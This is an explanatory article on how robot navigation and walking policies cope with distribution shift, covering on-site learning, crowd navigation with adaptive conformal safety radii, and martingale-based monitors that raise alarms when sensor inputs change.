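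The reward depends on how similar the robot's current view is to the goal picture, on a scale whose top value is 1. The robot earns 10 points for stopping at a similarity of at least 0.75, and 2 points the first time the similarity passes each of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. It loses 0.01 points per step and 0.1 per collision. A successful trip of 100 steps therefore earns

10 + 3 × 2 − 100 × 0.01 = 15 points,

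and 20 collisions on the way would reduce this only to 13. The physical robot had a separate laser scanner for avoiding obstacles, but Yin and colleagues concede that nothing explicitly limits exploration where safety is critical.

Every 100 steps, the system updates the policy using recorded trips. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward each movement will lead to, and the policy shifts towards movements with high estimates. To keep this stable, training keeps the critic's estimates low for unfamiliar movements and penalises the policy for choosing movements far from those used on earlier successful trips.

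Yin and colleagues tested a four-legged robot in three real places, using 100 instructions that it never trained on:

| Place | Success, start | Success, end | Steps per trip, start | Steps per trip, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 58% | 96% | 180 | 97 |
| Living room | 60% | 97% | 212 | 90 |
| Home | 49% | 87% | 232 | 118 |

The table lists progress by learning stage, with tests at equal intervals of clock time, so we can't calculate how many trips each percentage point of improvement took. Progress was also uneven in the laboratory, where the success rate fell from 76% to 70% between the early and middle stages before rising to 96%.

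A trip counted as successful if the robot stopped within 300 steps and received a positive reward. Training and testing therefore used the same similarity score, so a robot that learned to stop at a wrong place that looked right would pass. The researchers compared the 0.75 threshold with people's judgement of whether the robot had arrived, which makes this less of a concern.

For distribution shift, the important question is whether the surroundings changed while the robot was learning. In the three real places, the researchers report no planned change, so the gains mostly show a robot getting to know a new building. They did test a sudden change in simulation. After the robot had settled into one scene, they altered the scene and let it go on learning:

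| Stage | Success on its own tasks | Steps per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 71.2% | 125 |
| Just before the change | 98.9% | 83 |
| Just after the change | 68.5% | 122 |
| End | 96.4% | 83 |

The change erased almost all of the robot's gains on site, lowering its score to 68.5%, slightly below its early score. It then learned the altered scene about as well as the original. A version that cleared its memory after each trip did not recover, which suggests that the stored pictures were essential. The recovery is encouraging for a robot that has time to practise, but a hospital would have to accept nearly one failed trip in three at first. It would also need a robot linked to a powerful server, because the physical robot sent its camera images over a 5G connection to a remote computer.

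### Learning new conditions without losing old ones

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so changing them to suit new conditions can damage abilities it already had. The AllDayNav test ended in the altered scene, so it does not show whether the robot could still find its way around the original one.

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, did test for this kind of forgetting, but in walking rather than navigation. Their policies turn a commanded speed and direction into leg movements. The experiments used two simulated four-legged robots, the Unitree Go1 and Go2, a simulated G1 humanoid, and a physical Go2.

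TEMPO adjusts a trained policy while the robot walks, without rewards or correct answers. It uses the critic from the original training, unchanged. TEMPO stores up to about 16,000 sensor readings, preferring those for which the critic predicts a poor outcome. Every 128 steps, it changes the policy slightly towards movements that the critic rates more highly. An extra term discourages movements for which the critic's prediction is overconfident, because a critic trained on flat ground can be badly wrong on rocks.

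The researchers bolted weights to the two left calves of the physical Go2 and let the policy adapt for four minutes. The policy's average score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. They ran five trials for each of five commands, and each trial lasted only three seconds.

The researchers tested for forgetting in simulation by loading the Go2's calf or torso with more and more weight while the policy adapted, then removing the weight and stopping the adaptation. The adapted policy immediately walked as well on flat ground as the original had. In a separate check, adapting when nothing had changed did no measurable harm.

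This result may not apply to navigation. A weight on the leg changes the joint readings, so the policy can learn one response for a loaded leg and keep another for an unloaded one. In a building, the same view can require a different movement than before, as with the hospital's relocated linen cupboard. Learning the new route then replaces the old one unless some other input distinguishes the two situations, and the robot would have to relearn the old route if the cupboard moved back. Keeping a copy of the earlier policy would avoid that, but only if someone, or one of the failure alarms described later, detects when to switch back.

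## Pedestrians who stop behaving as they did in training

A policy that predicts where people will walk can become outdated even when the building and the street stay the same, because people change how they walk. Salazar-Miranda, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured such a change in *Shifting Patterns of Social Interaction* by comparing films of four public places in New York, Boston and Philadelphia. The urbanist William Whyte and his students filmed the places in 1979 and 1980, and other researchers filmed them again between 2008 and 2010. Software tracked each person through 638 minutes of film. Average walking speed rose 13%, from 1.25 to 1.41 metres per second, while the 15% rise the researchers quote fits the medians. The share of people lingering, defined as moving at less than 0.5 metres per second for over five seconds, fell from 43% to 26%.

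The MIT News article *Pedestrians now walk faster and linger less, researchers find*, about the study published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, mentions mobile phones and the spread of coffee shops as possible causes. Weather may also have contributed at one site, since the Bryant Park films were shot in an April and a December.

Average walking speed changed by only about half a centimetre per second each year, so a policy trained last year would hardly be affected. Differences between places are larger. In the later films, people averaged 1.50 metres per second on Chestnut Street in Philadelphia and 1.32 on the steps of the Metropolitan Museum in New York. A robot moved from the museum to Chestnut Street would encounter a slightly larger change in walking speed than occurred at either site over thirty years.

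The spread of speeds may matter more for a robot's navigation than the average. The standard deviation rose from 0.32 to 0.40 metres per second. If speeds followed a bell curve, the share of walkers faster than 2 metres per second would have risen from about 1% to about 7%. This estimate is rough, partly because the later cameras were lower, which may have affected the measurements.

These films contain no robots, so they can't show whether people who have passed a delivery robot fifty times still step aside for it.

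### Rushing people, a new walking rule and groups

Researchers mostly study the effect of such changes in simulated crowds. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) placed one robot among 20 simulated people in a square 12 metres wide. The robot could move at up to 1 metre per second and succeeded if it reached its goal within 50 seconds without touching anyone. During training, the simulated people all followed ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule under which each walker picks a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming the others will also adjust theirs. They avoided one another but ignored the robot.

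The researchers then tested the trained policies with three changes, one at a time. They let 20% of the people walk at up to 2 metres per second, replaced ORCA with the social force model, in which people repel one another somewhat like magnets, or gathered people into tight groups. The table gives success rates, with the share of trips that ended in a collision in brackets:

| Policy | As in training | Rushing people | Social force model | Groups |
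|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% (10.9%) | 69.7% (30.3%) | 91.3% (8.7%) | 75.7% (24.3%) |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1% (13.8%) | 73.2% (26.7%) | 92.5% (7.5%) | 81.8% (18.1%) |
| Yao, basic version | 92.7% (7.3%) | 74.2% (25.8%) | 95.7% (4.3%) | 71.1% (28.9%) |
| Yao, with uncertainty as an input | 94.1% (5.9%) | 77.0% (23.0%) | 97.4% (2.6%) | 83.1% (16.9%) |
| Yao, full method | 96.9% (2.9%) | 87.2% (12.8%) | 99.0% (1.0%) | 94.1% (5.7%) |

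SafeCrowdNav and CrowdNav++ are earlier learned policies. All five policies receive predictions of where people will be over the next few steps. The full method also estimates how wrong each prediction may be, and its training limits how far the robot may intrude into the uncertain area around each person.

When people rushed, the full method lost 9.8 points of success and the other policies lost between 13 and 19. Under a ten-point tolerance, the shift is benign for the full method and harmful for the rest. But the full method's collision rate more than quadrupled, from 2.9% to 12.8%, while SafeCrowdNav's nearly tripled. Few hospitals would accept a collision on one trip in eight, so a tolerance for a robot among people should cover collisions as well as success.

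Every learned policy did better when pedestrians followed the social force model than when they followed ORCA, as they had in training. ORCA walkers turn more sharply and pass closer to one another, so the unfamiliar crowd was easier to cross. An alarm that compared people's movements with the training data could correctly detect this change even though it did not harm the learned policies. Only a robot that itself steered by the social force model did worse. Its success rate fell from 15.6% to 12.1% because it ran out of time more often.

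Groups are common on real streets, and about a third of the people in both sets of films were walking with someone else. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in places such as stations, describes earlier research on how people walk alone or in groups, and notes that people in a queue move more slowly and stay closer together than people moving in other ways. A policy trained only on separate individuals has no examples of this behaviour. CrowdNav++ averaged 81.8% among groups, but copies trained with different random seeds varied by about 15 points around that average, so testing a single copy could be very misleading.

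When pedestrians rushed, adding the uncertainty estimate as an input raised the success rate by about 3 points, and making the policy keep out of the uncertain areas added another 10 (last three rows of the table). The extra caution also made trips slower. In the training conditions, successful trips took 17.5 seconds on average with the full method and 12.9 with the basic version.

### When people stop giving way

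Yao and colleagues also trained their full method among simulated people who avoid the robot. The resulting policy succeeded on 99.1% of trips among such people. When the people ignored the robot, success fell to 50.5%, and nearly all the other trips ended in collisions. The policy had apparently learned to rely on people stepping aside.

This change of response suggests what could happen if people got used to a robot and stopped making room for it. But the simulation covers only the extreme case in which nobody yields, while real crowds include both people who step aside and people looking at their phones.

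The policy trained among people who ignored the robot succeeded on 96.9% of trips with such people and on 99.9% with people who avoided it. At least in simulation, an engineer who expects pedestrians to become less accommodating can therefore train for that case with little effect on the success rate if they still avoid the robot.

### A safety radius that adjusts itself

The uncertainty estimate comes from adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès. It builds on ordinary conformal prediction, which finds the radius that would have covered, say, 90% of past prediction errors. A circle of that radius around the next predicted position contains the person about 90% of the time. This works only if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If people start to rush, the new errors are larger and the circle is too small.

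Adaptive conformal inference instead corrects the radius after every step. Let r be the radius, a the share of misses the engineer will accept, and g the size of the correction. After each prediction, the software checks where the person actually went and sets the new radius to

r − g(a − miss),

where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.1 metres, a miss increases the radius by 9 centimetres and a hit shrinks it by 1 centimetre.

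Suppose that a radius of 0.30 metres has been enough for someone strolling down a corridor, and that the person then breaks into a run, so that the robot needs 0.60 metres. The radius grows as follows:

| Step | Radius before the step | Needed | Result | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.60 m | Miss | 0.39 m |
| 2 | 0.39 m | 0.60 m | Miss | 0.48 m |
| 3 | 0.48 m | 0.60 m | Miss | 0.57 m |
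| 4 | 0.57 m | 0.60 m | Miss | 0.66 m |
| 5 | 0.66 m | 0.60 m | Hit | 0.65 m |

The radius then shrinks one centimetre at a time until it drops below 0.60 and causes another miss. In the long run there is one miss for every nine hits, which is the 10% miss rate the engineer asked for.

A larger g makes the radius react faster but also fluctuate more. With g = 0.2 metres, two misses would be enough, and with 0.05 metres it would take seven. Yao and colleagues run three such rules side by side, with g at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 metres, and favour whichever has recently given the best estimates. The policy stays fixed after training, and only the radii it receives as inputs adapt. The rule also doesn't signal that behaviour has changed, so it can't replace an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate.

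### What the guarantee leaves out

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the corrections. Over T steps, the radius changes in total by g × (number of misses − aT). Rearranging this gives

share of misses = a + (final radius − starting radius) / (gT).

If prediction errors never exceed 1 metre, the radius can't drift by much more than that, so the last term shrinks as T grows. With g at 0.1, it is at most about 0.055 after 200 steps and 0.0055 after 2,000. The result doesn't assume exchangeability, so it holds however often people change their behaviour. *SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, therefore describes the coverage as provable.

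But the guarantee covers only the average. A robot can meet it by being right when the corridor is quiet, even if it is wrong whenever someone suddenly changes pace. The update rule tends to produce this pattern because the radius grows only after a miss. In the example above, all four misses come immediately after the person starts to run. At four steps per second, they last one second, in which someone moving at 2 metres per second covers 2 metres. Predictions further ahead take longer to correct because the robot has to wait to see whether they were right. The first moments after a person comes into view are also risky, since the software has no record of errors for that person and starts from a preset radius.

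Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured when the misses occur. They retested the method of Yao and colleagues in a similar simulator, with new changes in behaviour. In one, 11 or 12 people cut across the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. In another, people from both sides merged into a narrow stream. The target was 90% coverage. For predictions one step ahead, the circles achieved the following:

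| Time since the start | Crossing people | Merging people |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 88% | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 52% | 59% |
| 20 seconds | 91% | 89% |

When people were crossing, coverage at 10 seconds was barely above 50%. The circles' average area in that test grew from 1.07 square metres at 10 seconds to 2.06 at 20 seconds, but many of the trips were over by then. Averaged over all steps, coverage was 77% with crossing people and 83% with merging people. Both averages missed the target, partly because trips are short and partly because the software caps the radius at 1 metre. Li and colleagues note that such a cap removes the guarantee.

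### Ellipses instead of circles

Li and colleagues also questioned the use of a circle for the uncertain area. If a person speeds up unexpectedly, the prediction is wrong mainly along the direction of walking. A circle large enough to cover this error also blocks space on both sides of the person that the robot could have used. For example, if the errors reach 0.6 metres along the path and 0.2 metres across it, a circle needs a radius of 0.6 metres and covers 1.13 square metres, whereas an ellipse with those half-lengths covers 0.38.

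The method keeps a running record of the direction and size of the errors for each person. This record determines the ellipse's proportions and orientation, and adaptive conformal inference determines its size. On average, the ellipses had 60% less area than the circles but contained the person more often. Average one-step coverage rose from 77% to 81% with crossing people and from 83% to 87% with merging people, but both remained below the target.

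| Policy | As in training | Crossing people | Merging people | People who speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 87.6% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| Method of Yao and colleagues | 97.3% | 70.6% | 77.4% | 69.8% |
| Circles, new training | Not given | 72.3% | 80.6% | 74.5% |
| Ellipses, new training | 97.8% | 77.7% | 84.8% | 75.4% |

The new training raises the penalty for intruding on people based on the worst 5% of recent trips instead of the average trip. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the shape, which raised success by 5.4 points when people were crossing but by only 1.0 point when people sped up during the trip. In the latter case, most of the improvement came from the training.

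With the ellipses, the robot collided less often but spent more of its time in places that people were about to walk through (6.1% against 4.3% in the merging test). Someone walking there might find it more intrusive.

### Freezing or colliding

A robot can avoid nearly all collisions by keeping far away from everyone, but in a dense crowd it then has nowhere to go. Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. A rough calculation shows how quickly the space runs out. If people stand at random with an average of d people per square metre, and the robot's centre must stay at least R metres from each of them, the share of the floor it can't use is

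1 − e^(−πdR²).

The crowd that Yao and colleagues used has a density d of 20/144, or about 0.14 people per square metre. If R is the safety radius plus 0.6 metres for the bodies of the robot and an average person, increasing the safety radius from 0.30 to 0.60 metres raises the blocked share from 30% to 47%, which still leaves plenty of routes. At one person per square metre, the same change raises the blocked share from 92% to 99%.

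Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, trained several policies, each to keep a different fixed distance from people. The robot often hit someone when it had no required distance, and often ran out of time when it had to stay more than 0.1 metres away. They then trained a policy that varies the distance from person to person. A network estimates how far someone's movements depart from ORCA, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the policy learns to leave 0.2 metres plus that score in metres. It leaves 0.2 metres for a predictable walker and 0.7 metres for an erratic one who scores 0.5.

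Pohland and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated scenes with up to 20 people, who followed a mixture of ORCA and two rules absent from training. The original policy, SARL, succeeded in 74% of the scenes and had 153 collisions. The new policy succeeded in 87% and had 28 collisions. Adding random movements to the training pedestrians by itself reduced the collisions to 39. When the policy also received the unpredictability scores but didn't have to keep a larger distance, it had 84 collisions. As in the tests by Yao and colleagues, an estimate of uncertainty helped little until training made the policy act on it. Pohland and colleagues concede that keeping more distance works less well in tight spaces.

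Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested much denser crowds. They trained policies with 11 to 16 people in a square only 3 metres wide, then added more. They counted a trip as a safe success only if the robot reached its goal without any collision:

| Method | 11 people | 15 people | 17 people | 19 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 86.4% |
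| ORCA, given exact positions | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| SARL | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 16.6% | 9.8% |

ORCA controls the robot here. It doesn't learn from data, so it can't suffer from distribution shift in the usual sense, but it froze more often as the crowd grew because fewer velocities were free of collisions. The new method was almost never stationary and reached the goal on over 98% of trips at every density, so with 21 people, more than a tenth of its trips reached the goal after a collision. A success rate that ignored collisions would not have shown the decline.

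The new method penalizes the robot for coming close to people, but reduces this penalty when many people are near. Otherwise, the penalty would grow with the crowd and outweigh the reward for making progress. With 21 people, the safe success rate was 86.4% with the reduced penalty, 80.4% with the full penalty and 79.6% with no such penalty.

How the software presents the crowd to the policy made a far larger difference. The network has a fixed number of input slots, one per person, sorted from nearest to furthest, and unused slots hold a constant. The new method fills slots for only a limited number of the nearest people. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limit, safe success stayed at 94.8% with 15 people but dropped to 25.4% with 17 and 2.0% with 21. The extra people were the furthest from the robot and should hardly have mattered. But their slots had held only the constant in training,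 and the software rescales each input according to how much it varied in training, so an ordinary position in one of those slots produced values the policy had never received. Tests with up to 16 people would not have revealed this fault.

### From simulated crowds to real ones

Success rates in one simulator are a poor guide to success rates in another. A robot steered by ORCA succeeded on 68% of trips in the tests by Yao and colleagues and on 95% in the lightest crowd used by Zhang and colleagues, even though Zhang's crowd was far denser than Yao's. One likely reason is that ORCA relies on others to give way, and the simulated people in Yao's tests ignored the robot. The arena sizes and time limits also differed.

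Comparisons between policies in the same simulator are more reliable. Li and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, found that the method with adaptive circles did better than CrowdNav++ in every changed crowd. But its success rate fell by 20 to 28 percentage points in Li and colleagues' tests, compared with about 10 with rushing people in the original paper. How robust a policy appears depends heavily on which changes researchers test.

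Some faults found in simulation would also occur on a real robot. The problem with the extra input slots is in the software, so a real seventeenth person would trigger it too. Simulated collision rates are much less likely to match real ones, because real people usually try not to walk into a robot and simulated robots receive everyone's exact position. The physical robot used by Yao and colleagues had to find people with a laser scanner that made about six scans per second, and they list missed detections among its limitations.

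All three groups that worked on unpredictable pedestrians also ran their policies on physical robots. Yao and colleagues describe trips across an outdoor terrace through sparse and dense groups of people. In one trial, the area of uncertainty around a person who stopped walking shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. These demonstrations included too few counted trips to estimate how often the robots would collide.

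In their robot test, Pohland and colleagues used a much simpler kind of unfamiliar behaviour, people who stood still or stopped walking. The policy had been trained only with simulated pedestrians who kept moving. On the pavements that Whyte filmed, 43% of people were lingering, and thirty years later the figure was 26%.

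## Alarms that watch for changed inputs

An input alarm alerts engineers when new sensor data differ from old data, which a self-adjusting safety radius does not do. A hospital might run such an alarm for years, so the main statistical difficulty is avoiding false alarms over that whole period.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test compares two batches of data, such as the brightness of this week's images and of the training images. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. An engineer who sounds the alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, but that is the risk for a single test. With a new test on fresh data every day, the probability of at least one false alarm in n days is

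1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 51% after two weeks and 99% after 90 days. If each test uses all the data collected so far, the risk grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But a test repeated for ever will still raise a false alarm eventually.

The engineer could divide the 5% among a year's tests and sound the alarm only when a day's p-value is below 0.00014. The alarm would then react slowly, and the engineer would have to fix the number of tests in advance. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) notes that tests designed for a single batch either lose their guarantee or become very inefficient when engineers run them continuously.

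### A bet that should not grow

A betting test replaces the p-value with an imaginary gambler's stake. The software shuffles one image from an earlier trip with one from the latest trip, and the gambler bets on which is newer. If the images are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the newer one. Any fixed rule picks the same image regardless of which was taken first, so its chance of being right is one half, whether the rule is a guess based on brightness or a large neural network.

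Suppose that the stake starts at 1, and that a right guess multiplies it by 1.4 and a wrong guess by 0.6. With even chances, the average multiplier is (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. Statisticians call the stake in a fair game a martingale. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, use a result that Jean Ville published in 1939 and that now bears his name. Ville's inequality limits how often such a stake can grow large:

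P(the stake ever reaches 1/α times its starting value) ≤ α.

With α at 0.05, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose many gamblers each stop on reaching 20. Fair bets leave their average stake at 1. No stake can fall below zero, so if more than 5% of the gamblers reached 20, the average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1. An engineer can therefore check the stake after every trip, for as long as the robot runs, and sound the alarm at 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

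As an illustration, suppose that builders repaint a corridor and the gambler now guesses right 70% of the time. The logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

per guess. It has to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 36 guesses. If the gambler is right only 60% of the time, the same bet loses slightly (−0.002 per guess) and might never set off the alarm. Smaller bets, with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, would reach 20 after about 149 guesses. The size of the bets affects how soon the alarm sounds, but the limit on false alarms holds for any fair bet.

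### Guessing which image is newer

Luo and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for robots that repeat a task. They divide the robot's past images into an older set, a more recent set and a held-back set. A small neural network learns to tell older images from more recent ones. After each new trip, the software picks one random image from that trip and one from the held-back set, and the network predicts which is newer. The software then adds the new image to the recent set and trains the network a little more, so the network can learn to recognise changes that have not occurred before.

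After n guesses, of which S were right, the stake is

e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ, with e ≈ 2.718.

Each right guess multiplies the running score by about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, which keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. Even a network that always guesses right needs 13 guesses to reach 100.

The main test used a flight simulator in which an aircraft taxied along a runway, steering by camera. The monitor had images from mornings and afternoons, then received evening images in order from 5 pm. Luo and colleagues compared it with an older method, the conformal martingale, which scores each new image by its distance from the nearest earlier one and bets on how that score ranks among earlier scores. They ran each monitor 100 times:

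| Monitor | Average trips before the alarm | Runs without an alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal martingale on pretrained image features | 37.4 | 1 | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal martingale on raw images | 161.2 | 34 | 7:25 pm |

With a vision network trained only on morning images, the aircraft consistently failed after about 6:20 pm, so the new monitor gave over an hour's warning. It raised the alarm after an average of 14.5 trips, close to the minimum of 13. The monitor's network may have had an advantage, because it had trained on mornings and afternoons and could have learned how the light changes through the day. When the researchers slightly misaligned the camera, the monitor took an average of 21.8 trips to raise the alarm. In 300 runs of 200 trips with no change, it raised two false alarms.

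The hardware test used a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table to imitate a spacecraft docking by camera. After each trip, the researchers used a white strip to cover a little more of the docking target, the one object the robot steered by. The alarm sounded on trip 21, and the robot first failed on trip 30. Neither version of the older method raised an alarm before that failure. The gradual change suited the monitor, which needs at least 13 trips.

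### Which part has changed

An engineer who gets an alarm also has to know what to repair. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, run several of these monitors at once on different parts of the system. One compares camera images. Another compares the vision network's outputs, the aircraft's estimated distance from the centreline and its heading error. A third uses image features that respond strongly to brightness. The first alarm indicates the kind of change:

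| Change | Image monitor | Output monitor | Brightness monitor | Right monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier camera | 15.5 trips | 26.2 trips | No alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 trips | 16.4 trips | No alarm | 100% |
| Different brightness | 23.0 trips | 28.8 trips | 17.7 trips | 89% |

On the floating robot, the output monitor detected an "environment shift" after 18.2 trips on average, while the conformal martingale took 58.3. The shift was a new starting position that led the robot along a different path, so this test is weak evidence about renovated buildings. With a noisy camera, the gap was smaller: the output monitor took 23.5 trips and the martingale took 31.9.

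A correct diagnosis led to a better repair in the simulator. Hindy and colleagues measured the error in the aircraft's estimated position and heading, which was 0.17 before any change:

| Response | Error with a noisy camera | Error at a new airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Replace the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |
| Retrain, favouring recent images | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Retrain on all images equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |

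The diagnosis is not guaranteed to be correct. The image and output monitors both eventually sounded after every change, so an engineer has to diagnose the change by which one sounded first. Each monitor also adds to the risk of a false alarm. If three monitors each have a 1% chance of ever sounding without cause, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 3%.

### Adapting to a change before raising an alarm

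Luo and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm for any change it can detect, including harmless ones. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to avoid alarms when a model's stored data can account for the change. Their monitor scores each prediction by its error and calculates a conformal p-value (p), the share of stored errors at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A gambler who expects larger errors can multiply the stake by 1.5 − p each time. A p-value of 0.1 then multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

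WATCH adds weights to this calculation. Suppose the hospital's linen robot predicts how long each trip will take, and night trips, which are harder to predict, rise from 10% of all trips to 50%. An unweighted monitor would register a run of large errors and sound the alarm. WATCH counts each stored night error five times as heavily as before and each day error about half as heavily. The large errors then look normal, because the robot predicts night trips no worse than before. In practice, a second neural network estimates the weights by learning to distinguish new inputs from old ones.

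A separate monitor compares only the inputs and decides when the reweighting starts. Together with the error monitor, it gives a rough diagnosis. If both monitors' stakes grow large, the inputs have probably moved too far from the stored data for reweighting to help. If only the error monitor's stake grows, the same inputs now lead to different results. For example, a trip along the usual corridor at the usual hour might take twice as long.

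The tests used tables of data and photographs, not robots. In medical-spending data with a harmless change after the 500th case, the unweighted monitor raised an unnecessary alarm and WATCH did not. WATCH also raised no alarm when Prinster and colleagues brightened some photographs slightly, but it did when they brightened 70% of them severely. When the change did affect the relation between inputs and answers, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method of tracking errors directly.

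WATCH needs correct answers to calculate its errors, and a robot gets these for trip times but rarely for what it perceives. The first four versions of the paper also omitted a condition from the main theorem, that new observations may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The fifth version includes a counterexample with only three observations to show that the theorem can fail without this condition. Prinster and colleagues state that the condition holds for the case they tested, so their experimental results stand. The condition would often fail within a single trip, because what the camera records next depends on where the robot has just been.

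### Changes that come after a long quiet period

In all the robot tests above, the change began when the monitor started or soon afterwards. Real robots may run for months before anything changes, and a stake that can grow quickly also shrinks quickly during that time. With Luo and colleagues' bets, 100 trips without a change typically reduce the stake to about six millionths of its starting value. The alarm would then need 44 right guesses in a row instead of 13.

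Liu and colleagues measured this effect in an earlier monitor and found that its typical delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal observations. They address this by dividing the starting stake among many gamblers who start betting on different dates. In the example with multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6, if a change comes after 1,000 quiet guesses, a single gambler who is then right 70% of the time needs about 1,100 more guesses, mostly to recover the earlier losses. If the stake is divided equally among 1,000 starting dates, the gambler who starts when the change comes has no losses to recover and needs about 120 guesses to turn 1/1,000 into 20. The combined stake is still a fair bet, so the false-alarm limit holds.

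Liu and colleagues prove that some delay of this kind is unavoidable, but with their method it grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. In tests on synthetic data and damaged photographs, their monitor detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier monitors when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations. The software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) also includes a version that restarts its bets, so engineers no longer have to write their own.

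Whether the alarm sounds also depends on which old data it compares new observations against. The conformal martingale adds each one to its comparison set. After a repaint, the set gradually fills with images of the new walls, so later images stop looking unusual, and an alarm that hasn't sounded by then may never sound.

A fixed comparison set avoids this, but if its images happen to be slightly darker than usual, normal images look bright and the gambler can profit although nothing has changed. Liu and colleagues therefore charge a small fee on each bet, large enough to cover the likely error in the comparison set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead works out exactly how earlier results change the odds of the next one and adjusts the bets to match. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026)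 tests for false alarms without proving a limit on them.

Luo and colleagues' monitor also draws its old images from a limited set, so it has to reuse some in a long run. Their proof assumes that earlier guesses give no information about later ones, which may not be true once an image is reused. The two false alarms in 300 runs suggest that the error is small over 200 trips, but they don't show what happens over several years.

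### Consecutive video frames

Consecutive camera frames are not exchangeable, because they show nearly the same scene in the same light. One unusual view, such as a lorry parked outside a window, produces a long run of unusual frames. A camera that takes 30 images per second could give the gambler 36 guesses in just over a second, so the stake can grow very large on what amounts to one observation.

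Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the damage in forecasting rather than vision. Their monitor tracked the errors of 96-step forecasts. Consecutive forecasts shared 95 steps, much as consecutive frames share most of a scene. The alarm threshold was meant to guarantee false alarms in at most 5% of runs, or 3 in 60. The monitor raised false alarms in 2 or 3 of 60 simulated runs with independent data, but in 58 or 59 when the only difference was that the data overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the researchers gave the monitor the true model. On real records of electricity, traffic and weather, the same spacing reduced the share of runs with an alarm from about 65% to about 4%, though conditions may have changed during those records.

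This is why Luo and colleagues use one image per trip. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) also judges each trip as a whole, but keeps more of the information. It scores every moment of a two-armed robot's movement, smooths the scores and uses the highest. Its guarantee covers each movement separately, so with a 5% limit per trip, a robot that makes 84 normal trips could raise about four false alarms.

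Using whole trips makes the alarm slow. Spot, the inspection robot described earlier, made 84 trips in 49 days at its test facility. At that rate, 13 guesses would take about a week and 36 would take three weeks. Luo and colleagues suggest that a large fleet could react faster, with each robot's trip counting separately. But trips by twenty robots in the same snowstorm have much the same problem as twenty consecutive frames, because the storm makes all their images unusual.

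*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps every time step without assuming exchangeability. It checks a robot's position estimates, each with a range that should contain the true position a stated share of the time. The bets remain fair if that share is correct at every step, given everything that has happened so far, which is a stricter requirement than being correct on average. The monitor also needs true positions to check the ranges against, so it would suit a test site with motion-tracking cameras better than a hospital.

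### Days and seasons

Daily and seasonal cycles cause another kind of false alarm, in which the inputs have changed but the policy still works. Luo and colleagues' evening alarm was useful because the aircraft couldn't steer in the dark. If its policy had steered well at night, the alarm would still have sounded on the first evening of use. That would formally be a correct detection, because the evening images did differ from the stored ones, but it would waste the time of the engineer who had to investigate it.

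Including night images in the comparison set helps prevent false alarms only if the order of the trips is unrelated to the time of day. In the test with the camera knocked askew, both old and new images came from random times between 8 am and 10 pm, and 100 runs with an unchanged camera produced no false alarms. But a working robot makes its trips in chronological order, so on a long winter evening it could send the monitor a dozen dark images in a row. A network that has learned to associate darkness with recent images would then win most of its bets.

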